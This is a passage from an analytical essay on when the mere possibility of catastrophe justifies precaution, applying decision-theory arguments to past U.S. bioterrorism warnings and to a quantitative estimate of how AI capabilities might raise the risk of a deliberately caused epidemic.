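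The defender could instead propose a narrower restriction, in which a developer refuses to give anonymous users detailed help with dangerous pathogens but leaves everything else available, including most of what vaccine researchers need. A is now only the help that the developer would withhold, and it is much less plausible that an anonymous user would have turned that help into a vaccine that stopped a pandemic. This version has a good chance of passing, but the chance would be lower if many honest researchers lost answers they needed and had no way to prove who they were.

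People who oppose any restriction on AI because it could give us vaccines are also arguing from a mere possibility, in this case of a benefit, and the same tests apply to their argument. Hansson discusses a similar claim, that we should develop nanotechnology because it could make desalination cheap. Nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would do that, so the possibility was a reason to support research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular. Likewise, a vaccine could come from conventional research, or from an AI system whose developer refuses only a few kinds of request.

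We apply the test of alternative causes by asking whether such a pandemic is just as plausible with AI restricted. The anthrax attacks of 2001 show that people will use biological weapons without AI, and a trained biologist can read journals and consult colleagues. But anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so the attacks are little evidence of whether people could cause a pandemic without AI.

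The test compares how plausible an attack is with and without unrestricted AI, so pointing out that an attack is possible either way doesn't defeat the argument for restriction. The difference depends on *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use an AI system rather than the tools they would otherwise have. The argument passes the test if uplift is greater than zero, because a pandemic is then more plausible with unrestricted AI than without it, and fails if uplift is zero. Someone who says that terrorists could find everything in a library is claiming that uplift is close to zero, and that claim needs evidence.

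The defender can revise the argument to say that AI could enable someone who otherwise couldn't cause a pandemic to do so. This rules out the reply that the person would have succeeded anyway, but it doesn't establish that such people exist. If everyone who wants to cause a pandemic but lacks the knowledge also lacks a laboratory, advice alone won't enable any of them to cause one.

The version most likely to pass both tests is therefore modest: an AI system could give an anonymous user dangerous help that is hard to get elsewhere, so its developer should withhold that help from anonymous users. Anyone defending even this version has to judge that misuse of the help is more plausible than an equally important benefit, and that an attack is more plausible with the help than without it.

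Hansson wanted to avoid relying on probabilities implicitly, so he counts B′ as "not less plausible" than B if it is at least as plausible, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. Ignorance therefore counts against the original argument. Once an opponent has found an equally grave rival possibility, the argument's proponent has to show that B is more plausible, which already involves a rough comparison of likelihoods. A bare possibility is enough only when it has no serious rival, as in the pistol example.

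In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Gregor Betz (2016), a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls such exchanges "weak and preliminary", because a more detailed analysis will make them obsolete, though they may help people to construct one. Hansson later made the tests one stage of a longer procedure. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) first searches for possibilities that point in different directions, then asks scientists to make them more specific or refute them. After applying the two tests, he considers how serious the remaining possibilities are, giving weight to dangers that are new, that interfere with complex systems, or that, like a contagious disease, have no limits in space or time. Finally, he looks for a decision that people will still be able to defend in retrospect.

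### Clarke's case for thinking about the worst

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, defends attention to worst cases without claiming that possibility settles what to do. In *Possibilistic thinking*, he offers it as a complement to probabilities. In his earlier book, *Worst Cases* (2005), he accepts that we need probabilities but warns against focusing on them so much that we forget what could happen. He gives the example of airline passengers in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*. They fly because they know a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. He thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the probability and the consequences.

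He also points to life insurance. You will probably not die today, yet we call people irresponsible if they do not insure themselves. The example supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to, because people who buy insurance consider the probability of death as well as the worst case. A family can sensibly insure against an unlikely death because the loss would ruin it, but insurers base premiums on how likely the death is, and most people would refuse a policy that cost too much.

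Clarke is more convincing about preparation. He described the flooding of New Orleans in *Worst Cases* before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. He says engineers knew how to prevent the flood, and social scientists knew how many people would stay behind and what they would need. Officials who had worked through that scenario would have known what to have ready, even if they could not predict the year of the storm. He would also give resources to local communities, because the first person to help in a disaster is usually someone nearby. This would be useful in a fire, a flood or an epidemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on the probability of any one of them.

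### What counts as possible?

Clarke devotes part of his book to telling a good "what if" from a bad one. Betz offers a standard for doing so, by which a scenario is possible if it is consistent with what we currently know. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, distinguishes several types of possibility. A scientist *verifies* a possibility by showing that it fits existing knowledge, and *falsifies* it by showing that existing knowledge rules it out. A worldwide influenza pandemic is a verified possibility, since several have happened. Many scenarios have been neither verified nor falsified, probably including a virus that spreads as easily as seasonal influenza and kills most of the people it infects.

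Ignoring that group would be a mistake. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made this error in 2001 by basing its range for future sea levels entirely on climate model simulations. The models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range omitted outcomes that nobody had ruled out. Betz finds a related gap in the safety case for CERN's collider. The physicists refuted every hypothesis they knew of on which a black hole would consume the Earth, but they could not refute hypotheses that nobody had yet thought of. Betz still presumes that the collider is safe.

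Betz is just as critical of people who plan for one scenario as if it were the only one. In 2015 an auditor estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion, and the responsible minister concluded that this was enough. Friedman also chose a single scenario, but from the pessimistic end of the range, when he told Americans to assume the worst about smallpox. If the range is wide enough, a person can justify any recommendation by choosing a suitable point in it.

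He also distinguishes what is possible from what someone is able to do. The number of sun-like stars in our galaxy could be even, but nobody can make it even. "AI could help someone cause a pandemic" is similarly ambiguous. It may mean only that nothing we know rules this out, or that an actual person with an existing AI system would be able to do it. Evidence for the first claim is much easier to find, and listeners can easily mistake it for evidence for the second.

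The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that Betz's standard, consistency with everything we know, is too demanding to apply. His paper *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* instead counts a scenario as possible if it is consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are. Like Betz, he prefers possibilities to probabilities for many climate predictions, because nobody can tell how far the models' errors distort the probabilities. Around 2010, for example, modelers could make a major Atlantic current collapse in their simulations only by adding about ten times as much fresh water as scientists thought had caused past collapses. A low probability of collapse from those models would have been poor evidence that the current was safe. Corey Dethier replies in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* that such problems do not justify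 rejecting probabilities in general, and at most call for comparing the two approaches case by case. His position seems right for biological risks too, since the record of laboratory infections is enough to estimate at least a rough rate, whereas nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

### The cost of acting on the worst case

The security technologist Bruce Schneier is much more hostile to worst-case thinking, which he defines in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) as imagining the worst outcome and then acting as if it were certain. This is close to Cheney's one per cent doctrine. He objects that it covers only half of a cost-benefit calculation, since people who reason this way look at what could go wrong and neglect the drawbacks of the precaution. He also argues that it requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare cannot happen,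 which is impossible, and that it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine.

Schneier's most damaging objection is that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite. If airlines fly near volcanic ash, planes could crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs for transplant may not arrive in time. Hansson's test of alternative effects is designed for this situation, and many of Schneier's examples would fail it. His criticism does not apply to the pistol example, where the precaution has no drawback, and it largely does not apply to Clarke, who never proposed to treat the worst case as certain.

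Schneier's rule is that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. For AI, who has to justify themselves depends on what we count as the change, since a company that releases a more capable model and a government that stops it are both changing something.

Stricter decision rules can require people to ignore the downsides of precaution. Maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and strong versions of the precautionary principle can both justify acting on the mere possibility of catastrophe. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves that such versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

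The philosopher Christian Munthe accepts that we have strong reasons to guard against human extinction, but worries about how far those reasons extend. Before any decision, we could spend more time and money learning about the danger, and we usually stop when deciding becomes more important than being more certain. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) argues that an existential risk removes this stopping point, because nothing seems important enough to outweigh the loss of everything. Each such risk would then absorb all our resources, including what we now spend on clean drinking water or on keeping antibiotics effective.

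Munthe argues that requiring a minimum of evidence before taking a danger seriously doesn't avoid the question of how much effort an uncertain danger deserves, because we would have to answer that question to set the minimum.

Munthe sketches two other solutions. Suppose a government can use a new technology immediately, reject it forever, or first spend one of several amounts on investigating it. If one of the middle options is good enough, spending less would be irresponsible and spending more would be hard to justify. But Munthe cannot yet say what makes an option good enough. If the standard depends on the stakes of the decision, an existential risk will again push the government towards spending everything. He would therefore prefer a fixed standard.

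His second suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to set limits before starting. People are reluctant to begin vague projects with no end, and once they begin, they keep finding reasons to continue. Setting limits in advance helps with both problems, even if the limits are somewhat arbitrary. For instance, an AI developer could decide beforehand how long to hold back a model for biological testing and which findings would extend the delay.

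Munthe's problem is most serious when people treat the loss as unlimited. A pandemic that would kill 20 million people is a finite loss, so an expected-value calculation still gives a maximum worth paying to prevent it. Someone who warns that AI could help end humanity needs to explain why their argument would not justify spending everything to prevent it.

### When a possibility is enough

A possibility argument is sound when the precaution costs little, the danger is specific, and the precaution creates no comparable danger. These conditions follow from the formula for net value, (p₀ − p₁) × L − C. If the cost C is close to zero and the loss L is very large, even a tiny reduction in probability is worth having, so we don't need to estimate it. The reduction must still be greater than zero, so we need a specific reason to think the catastrophe is more likely without the precaution. If the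 precaution could itself cause a loss as large as L, we have to compare the probabilities of the two losses to know whether it helps.

To judge whether a precaution is cheap, we also have to count the cost of all the other precautions that the same reasoning would require. A thousand precautions at $1 million each cost $1 billion. People can imagine dangers without limit, so the total stays down only if we require a specific danger before acting.

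Friedman's plan to vaccinate the public against smallpox addressed a specific danger, but the vaccine would have killed hundreds of people, and the mere possibility of catastrophe doesn't justify that many deaths. A general restriction on AI would also do harm, and could prevent the development of a vaccine. The possibility of catastrophe may be enough to justify a developer refusing only to help anonymous users with dangerous pathogens, provided that few honest researchers lose anything important and the help isn't easy to find elsewhere.

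## Which kind of argument did the bioterrorism warnings of the 1990s and 2000s make?

By the time Friedman called for mass smallpox vaccination in 2003, Americans had heard eight years of warnings about biological terrorism. In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that expected an apocalyptic war, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. It later emerged that the sect had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraqi documents obtained that year showed that Iraq's biological weapons programme was larger than expected, and Western governments had discovered a huge secret Soviet programme between 1989 and 1992. American federal agencies spent $5.7 billion on combating terrorism in 1996, and the president requested $10 billion for 2000. Over the same period, the Department of Health and Human Services' bioterrorism budget rose from $7 million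 to a requested $230 million.

Some of the warnings, but not all, deserved the critics' complaint that officials were planning for the worst case without asking how likely it was.

### Warnings about likelihood

Lieutenant General Patrick Hughes, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified in January 1998 that chemical and biological weapons had a "high probability of being used over the next two decades", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Microbes and Mass Casualties*. This was a claim about probability, so evidence could count against it. If "high" meant 70% and the estimate were cut a hundredfold to 0.7%, Hughes would have had to withdraw the statement.

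But Hughes combined chemical with biological weapons and set no minimum number of victims, so a single poisoning could have proved him right. Someone deciding what to spend on preventing an epidemic needs the probability of an epidemic, which might be thousands of times lower.

Other officials and scholars argued that the danger was growing. Gordon Oehler of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Congress in 1996 that the potential for further chemical and biological attacks by extremists continued to grow. Carter, Deutch and Zelikow (1998), in *Catastrophic Terrorism*, wrote that terrorists had more varied motives than ever and might gain access to weapons of mass destruction, including "germ dispensers". Both statements may have been true, but a danger could grow tenfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 a year, and still not justify an expensive precaution.

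A popular slogan held that an attack was "not a question of if, but when". Many officials believed this, according to the Gilmore Commission's *First Annual Report to The President and The Congress* (1999). Congress had created the commission, under Governor James Gilmore of Virginia, to assess how well the country could respond to such an attack. The slogan sounds like a prediction, but it fits any probability above zero. If the annual chance of an attack is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one attack in n years is

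1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches certainty as n grows. At 1% a year, the average wait is 100 years. At 0.01% a year it is 10,000 years, and "when, not if" is just as true. The slogan is probability-insensitive, so it can't help anyone to decide how much to spend this year.

### Henderson's two arguments

Donald Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, worked on civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University in the late 1990s. In *The Looming Threat of Bioterrorism* (Henderson 1999), he gave no probability of an attack, but he made several judgements about likelihood. He thought only a few of the thousands of microbes that can infect people posed serious problems as weapons, with smallpox and anthrax far ahead of the rest. He also rejected the claim that almost anyone could make such a weapon, because few groups could obtain the most dangerous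 agents in a usable form.

Henderson was more specific about consequences. If an attack infected 100 people with smallpox, he expected about 1,000 more cases roughly two weeks later. The United States had 5 to 7 million doses of vaccine and no manufacturer, and he estimated that substantial new supplies would take at least three years.

Henderson wanted the government to train doctors to recognise these diseases, hire more state and local public-health staff, develop better vaccines and improve its intelligence on terrorists. Congress had just given the health department $133 million for 1999 to counter chemical and biological threats, including $51 million for an emergency stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines. He called this a beginning, but not a large sum for 50 states and at least 120 major cities, and did not estimate what the rest of the work would cost.

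He doesn't say in his article whether he would have asked for less if an attack were a hundred times less likely, but we can work out roughly how likely an attack would have to be to justify the spending. At $10 million for each death prevented, the value in the invented example, $133 million has to save about 13 lives a year. If the programme would save 10,000 people in a large attack, it breaks even when such an attack has a 1 in 750 chance of happening each year. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100 would approve the spending, but would reject it if the chance were a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10,000.

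The cut would not affect Henderson's other argument, that permanent public-health staff would also deal with new infections and food poisoning. Part of the money would be well spent even if nobody ever attacked, and Clarke later argued much the same about resources for local communities. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so a vaccine against it has no comparable everyday use, and the case for buying it depends much more on the probability of an attack.

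### Hoaxes, ease and vulnerability

President Bill Clinton told a firefighters' conference in March 1999 that threats involving weapons of mass destruction had increased fivefold since 1996. He said he did not want to cause panic, and called for a disciplined, long-term response to "a legitimate potential threat". His argument needed a probability of attack, and the count of threats he gave was a poor substitute. In 1998 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) conducted 112 criminal investigations related to biological materials, up from 22 the year before. Most involved threats or hoaxes, according to *Combating Terrorism* (1999), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A rise in hoaxes is weak evidence that anybody has a working weapon.

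The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate in 1998 that "the ease of manufacturing or obtaining" chemical and biological agents was disturbing. Ease affects the likelihood of a successful attack, which is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that they succeed. The Gilmore Commission compared such claims with the experience of Aum Shinrikyo. The sect had ample money, trained scientists and modern equipment, but it tried at least nine times to spread botulinum toxin or anthrax and failed every time. Experts consulted by GAO also thought that terrorists without a state laboratory would find it extraordinarily difficult to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The commission allowed that future terrorists might avoid Aum's mistakes, so the sect's failures lower the estimated chance of success but do not reduce it to zero.

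Other warnings started from the country's vulnerabilities. *America's Achilles' Heel* (Falkenrath, Newman and Thayer, 1998) examined how exposed open societies are to covert attack with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Like a hazard, a vulnerability makes harm possible without showing how likely it is. If terrorists lost interest in biological weapons tomorrow, American cities would be just as vulnerable to them. An argument from vulnerability alone is therefore a possibility argument.

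In *America's Achilles Heel*, Falkenrath and colleagues considered likelihood as well as vulnerability. A review for the Association of Former Intelligence Officers quotes their view that most potential attackers "lack the resources, knowledge, and skill" to exploit the vulnerabilities fully, which tempers the alarm in the book's title. Policymakers still moved quickly, and had acted on many of the book's recommendations by the time *Countering Terrorism* reviewed it in Issues in Science and Technology.

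### What the critics asked for

The GAO's main example was a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines that the health department was building. Several of the planned items did not match the agents that intelligence agencies thought terrorists were most likely to use. The list seemed to come from worst-case scenarios drawn up by an informal group of health and medical officials, who had followed no particular method and kept no record of their reasoning. The department planned its local response teams around a figure of 1,000 casualties, which it admitted was arbitrary.

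The auditors recommended that the FBI sponsor a national risk assessment. Specialists in intelligence, weapons, medicine and law enforcement would write plausible attack scenarios, rank them by likelihood and severity, and then choose countermeasures. The Defense Department, the CIA and the Justice Department agreed that the country needed such an assessment. The health department generally agreed, but said the auditors had underestimated the threat.

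GAO argued that without such an assessment, nobody could show whether the money spent on countering biological terrorism was going to the right things. It did not claim that the government was spending too much. Henry Hinton, a senior GAO official, told Congress that "the United States cannot fund all the possibilities that have dire consequences". His point about budgets resembles Hansson's complaint that people can construct possibility arguments without limit.

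Ranking the threats would not have been easy. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member of the subcommittee that had requested the audit warned that terrorism is partly irrational and that risk management tools will not always work on it. But officials still have to divide a budget among the threats, even if they can't rank them.

The Gilmore Commission was more ambivalent. It wrote that because the consequences of an attack could be so extreme, "even the remotest likelihood of one cannot be dismissed as insignificant", which sounds like a possibility argument. But it then criticised planners for concentrating on worst cases. It noted that fewer than 100 of the more than 9,000 terrorist incidents since 1968 showed any sign of a plot or attempt to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also disputed the assumption that preparing for the worst prepares a city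 for everything less serious, arguing that a city that had trained only for thousands of victims might respond badly in the first minutes of an attack on a few dozen.

These positions are consistent if "cannot be dismissed" means only that planners should include a remote catastrophe in their calculations, but the Gilmore Commission did not do the calculation. It asked for more attention to smaller, more likely attacks "in addition to" the large ones, without saying what to cut if there wasn't enough money for both. Some of this ambivalence may have come from the members themselves. The commission's *Minutes* show the chairman praising the draft as strong and factual, then wondering whether it reflected the nature of the risks.

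The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Rethinking Bio-Chemical Dangers* listed several harms that preparing for an attack could do, in addition to the expense. They included the erosion of civil liberties, a larger role for the military in domestic policing and less attention to threats against American bases abroad. Without estimates of their likelihood, these harms are only possibilities, but anyone who counts the possible attack should count them too.

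Milton Leitenberg, a specialist in biological weapons, continued the criticism after 2001. A review in Issues in Science and Technology quotes his conclusion that terrorist use of a biological agent is "an event of extremely low probability" but might kill many people. He worried much more about state biological weapons programmes, which he thought would weaken the norm against such weapons and make both countries and terrorists more likely to use them. In a later essay, Leitenberg collected official and expert claims from 2008, including one that a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon in terrorist hands was the greatest single threat to the nation.

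Leitenberg's own conclusion shares a weakness with many of the warnings he opposed. The phrase "low probability, high consequence" refers to the two numbers in an expected-value argument without giving either. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 10. People could reasonably call both threats low-probability and high-consequence, but the first justifies spending a hundred times as much as the second. The phrase is often used when nobody has weighed the danger, though it suggests that someone has.

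### The one per cent doctrine

Cheney did give a number. According to Suskind, he said the government should respond to a 1% chance as if it were a certainty. He was talking about a nuclear weapon, but the same rule could apply to a biological one.

Read literally, the doctrine uses the probability only to decide whether to respond. If the chance falls from 1% to 0.01%, the doctrine no longer requires a response, so it does not fail the hundredfold test the way Friedman's argument does. But if the chance rises from 1% to 50%, the response stays the same, because the government was already treating the threat as certain.

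The effect is clearest when there are many threats. Suppose intelligence officers report 100 unrelated plots, each with a 1% chance of being real. On average one will be real, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none is. A government that follows the doctrine responds as if all 100 were real. It spends far more than the danger justifies, and may take staff away from a plot that has a 50% chance of being real, because under the doctrine that plot has no priority over the others.

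Even this rule requires someone to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, and the government had no agreed method of doing so for biological attacks.

### An attacker who can change plans

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. A presidential directive had called for regular assessments to guide biodefence spending, so the department was attempting for biological weapons what the GAO had recommended seven years earlier. At the department's request, the National Research Council set up a committee to review the assessment.

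The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the department's results, and probability models far more detailed than the available data could support. It also objected that the assessors had assigned probabilities to a terrorist's choices much as an engineer assigns failure rates to the parts of a machine. Unlike a machine part, a terrorist can respond to defences, and one who learns that a city has prepared for one disease can choose another.

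An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a terrorist group is going to attack with disease A or disease B, either of which would kill 10,000 people. Analysts put the chance that it chooses A at 80%. The government can buy a drug that would prevent nine in ten deaths from A but does nothing against B. If the group's choice is fixed, the expected toll with the drug is

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,800,

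so the drug saves 7,200 lives on average. If the group finds out about the drug and switches to B, 10,000 people die and the drug saves nobody. The real value of Δp, the reduction in probability that the precaution buys, depends on how the attacker responds to it.

The drug may still be worthwhile if B, the weapon it would push the group towards, is harder to obtain or less deadly. Defences that work against many diseases, such as better surveillance, also leave an attacker fewer ways round them. The Council's book collected alternative methods for assessing how terrorists might behave.

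Properly modelling attackers' choices could make a biological attack look more or less likely. An intelligent attacker looks for the weakest point, so one could take the objection as support for worst-case thinking. But attackers also have limited money and skill, and they care about whether a plan will work. The Gilmore Commission thought that terrorists would mostly keep to guns and bombs for these reasons.

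DHS replied publicly that it valued the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions, which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

### What the quiet years can show

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people, and no mass-casualty biological attack followed in the rest of the decade. The letters fulfilled Hughes's forecast within four years, because he had not specified a number of victims. Many people thought they also confirmed the catastrophic scenarios. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagrees, because the anthrax appears to have come from an American biodefence laboratory far more capable than any terrorist group. On that view, the attack is better evidence of the danger from insiders than of what a group like Aum could do.

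If the annual probability of a larger attack, p, stayed constant from 1999 to 2013 and each year was independent of the others, the chance of seeing no such attack in those 15 years was (1 − p)¹⁵. We can use this formula to judge how much we can learn from the absence of one.

| Annual probability of a mass-casualty attack | Chance of 15 years without one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 1% | 86% |
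| 0.01% | 99.85% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual chance of 20% or more. It does little to help choose between 1% and 0.01%, since 15 quiet years are likely under either. Someone who started out thinking these two figures equally plausible should now give the lower one a 54% chance of being right. Yet the difference between them could determine whether a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year was worthwhile.

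The record is also a poor guide to the danger that would have existed without precautions. The government spent heavily on biodefence after 2001, so the record since then reflects p₁, the probability with precautions in place, while the value of the spending depends on p₀ − p₁, where p₀ is the probability without them. A defender of the programmes can say that the programmes kept the country safe, and a critic can say that there was never much to prevent. More years without an attack would not help decide between these views, but evidence of plots that the programmes disrupted or deterred would.

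No number of years without an attack can disprove the claim that one is possible. An attack would prove the claim true, but it would not show that the chance had been high, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

The experts whom Senator Richard Lugar surveyed in 2005 gave forecasts with a date and a probability, which are easier to check. In December 2008 a congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction warned that, unless the world acted decisively, terrorists were more likely than not to use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. In the first week of 2014, Mauroni (2014) pointed out in *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* that no such attack on the United States had occurred.

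One failed prediction is only limited evidence against a forecaster. If one person put the chance of an attack at 60% and another at 5%, they gave "no attack" chances of 40% and 95%, so the absence of an attack favours the second person's estimate by a little over two to one. The commission's forecast also applied only if the world failed to act, so its defenders can reply that the world did act. But if a forecaster gave ten unrelated events a 60% chance each and none happened, few people would still trust the forecaster's method, because the chance of that result would be about 1 in 10,000 if the estimates were right.

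## What do the numerical estimates of AI-enabled biological risk calculate?

The congressional commission's 2008 forecast covered an attack with any weapon of mass destruction. Someone deciding how to protect an AI system needs a much narrower estimate of how much the system's existence raises the probability of an epidemic. AI developers test whether a model can answer virologists' questions or help a beginner with laboratory work. The scores on these tests are not probabilities, and they don't measure that increase.

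In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, used test results to estimate probabilities and deaths. He considered only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are caused by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. This leaves out anthrax, state weapons programmes and groups the size of Aum Shinrikyo. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the largest difference to them. For the same reason, he regards his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI than to an estimate of it.

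### The six factors

Righetti multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

The first four differ among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. These are his central values for a world without further progress in AI.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
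|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with this training and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

The number of people, A, has the best supporting evidence. To estimate it, Righetti starts from American degree statistics, discounts older training, removes people who could not afford the equipment and scales the result up to a global figure.

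The laboratory success rate, L, is much harder to estimate. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses. Success also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half give up each time the effort required doubles. At that rate, of the people who put in a month, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. In a survey he drew on, most of the successes among STEM graduates came from the few who would persist for at least a year. To raise L greatly, an AI system would therefore have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

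O covers everything a laboratory experiment leaves out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding police attention. Righetti's methods gave about 20% for novices in general, but he raised the estimate because someone who has already succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable and determined than most. He also warned his reviewers against treating the stages as independent, as the Kansas assessors had done, because doing so makes the estimate too low.

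His summary table labels the O row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but he uses the figures as success rates. Multiplying A × L × O on that basis gives 19,500 capable PhDs, 52,000 STEM graduates and 26,000 others. The total of 97,500 people is close to the 89,000 he reports, whereas treating the figures as failure rates would give more than 230,000.

E is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic. Righetti puts it at about 20%, with a 90% credible interval of 10% to 40%. He estimates a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that can, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. These multiply to 16%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and sensibly withheld the details because they might help an attacker. As a result, readers can't examine this factor as they could examine Fouchier's hundredfold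 reductions, and can only substitute their own number.

For deaths, D, he uses the record of natural epidemics to estimate an average of 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on the rarest events. Most of the sources he compares imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

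Multiplying the number of capable people by R gives the expected number of attempts each year, which is 0.0059 by PhDs, 0.0016 by STEM graduates and 0.0003 by others. The total is about 0.0077, or one attempt every 130 years. A fifth of these attempts would start an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.15%, as Righetti reports. PhDs make up only a fifth of the capable people but about three quarters of the expected attempts, because he thinks they are ten times as likely to try as STEM graduates.

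### When AI passes the two marks

Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, STEM graduates use AI to write attack plans in two weeks, and a panel chosen by the American national security community gives the plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams of three with only the internet scored 3.5.

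He raises L from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles R for the two less trained groups, because more people might attempt something that had become easier. He leaves O unchanged because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Better planning advice should raise it, but the people who get through the laboratory stage would be less exceptional than before, which would lower it. The O values therefore stay the same, even though passing the second test is half of the scenario.

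Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates. Superforecasters are generalists who have made unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments. The ranges in the table are 90% credible intervals. Each figure for the reviewers is the group's median answer.

| Estimate | Without the AI capabilities | With both, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
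| Righetti: people able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Righetti: annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Righetti: deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: annual chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers: deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

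The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the probability rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have little training, and Righetti thinks such people are much less likely to try.

Nearly half of the increase comes from his assumption about R, that AI would tempt twice as many people to attack. If we keep his other changes but leave R unchanged, the annual probability is about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Neither of the two tests could confirm the assumption, and some of the reviewers wouldn't make it. One considered raising the figure and decided that doing so was "too speculative".

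The reviewers' agreement with Righetti supports his estimates less than it appears to. They read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, which may have drawn them towards his. Although the medians were similar, some of the individual 90% intervals didn't overlap, so at least one of those people must be badly wrong or overconfident. The six experts, taken separately, also expected AI to make less difference than he did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose to 350,000, about a third of his figure, and their estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

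If AI could also help to identify new viruses able to cause an epidemic, a third capability, Righetti's estimate of the probability would rise only slightly further, to 1.3% a year. His estimate of deaths would rise to 52,000, mainly because he assumes that such viruses would kill four times as many people on average.

The first two capabilities alone raise Righetti's estimate of the annual probability by 0.9 percentage points, which is the most that any safeguard on AI could remove. A safeguard that stopped half of the additional attacks would have a Δp of 0.45 points. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, following American government practice, so 12,000 additional deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion.

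### Are the "expected" deaths expected values?

Righetti estimates 14,000 deaths a year, but his last two factors give a higher number. Multiplying an annual probability of 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice his estimate.

The difference comes from how he combined the ranges. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values together and records the result, then repeats this 100,000 times. Righetti calls the outcome "expected deaths", but the captions and text with his charts identify the central figure as the 50th percentile. The 14,000 is therefore the median, the middle result when all the simulations are sorted from lowest to highest. The 2.5 million is an average, and if his range for deaths has the lopsided shape he generally assumes, its median is only about 1 million. 1.05% of 1 million is 10,500, much closer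 to 14,000.

An expected-value argument needs the mean, which can be far from the median in a lopsided distribution. Suppose ten estimates of the yearly death toll seem equally plausible, and nine are 1,000 while the tenth is 1 million. The median is 1,000 and the mean is 100,900. A government that based its spending on the median would ignore a one in ten chance of losing a million people every year.

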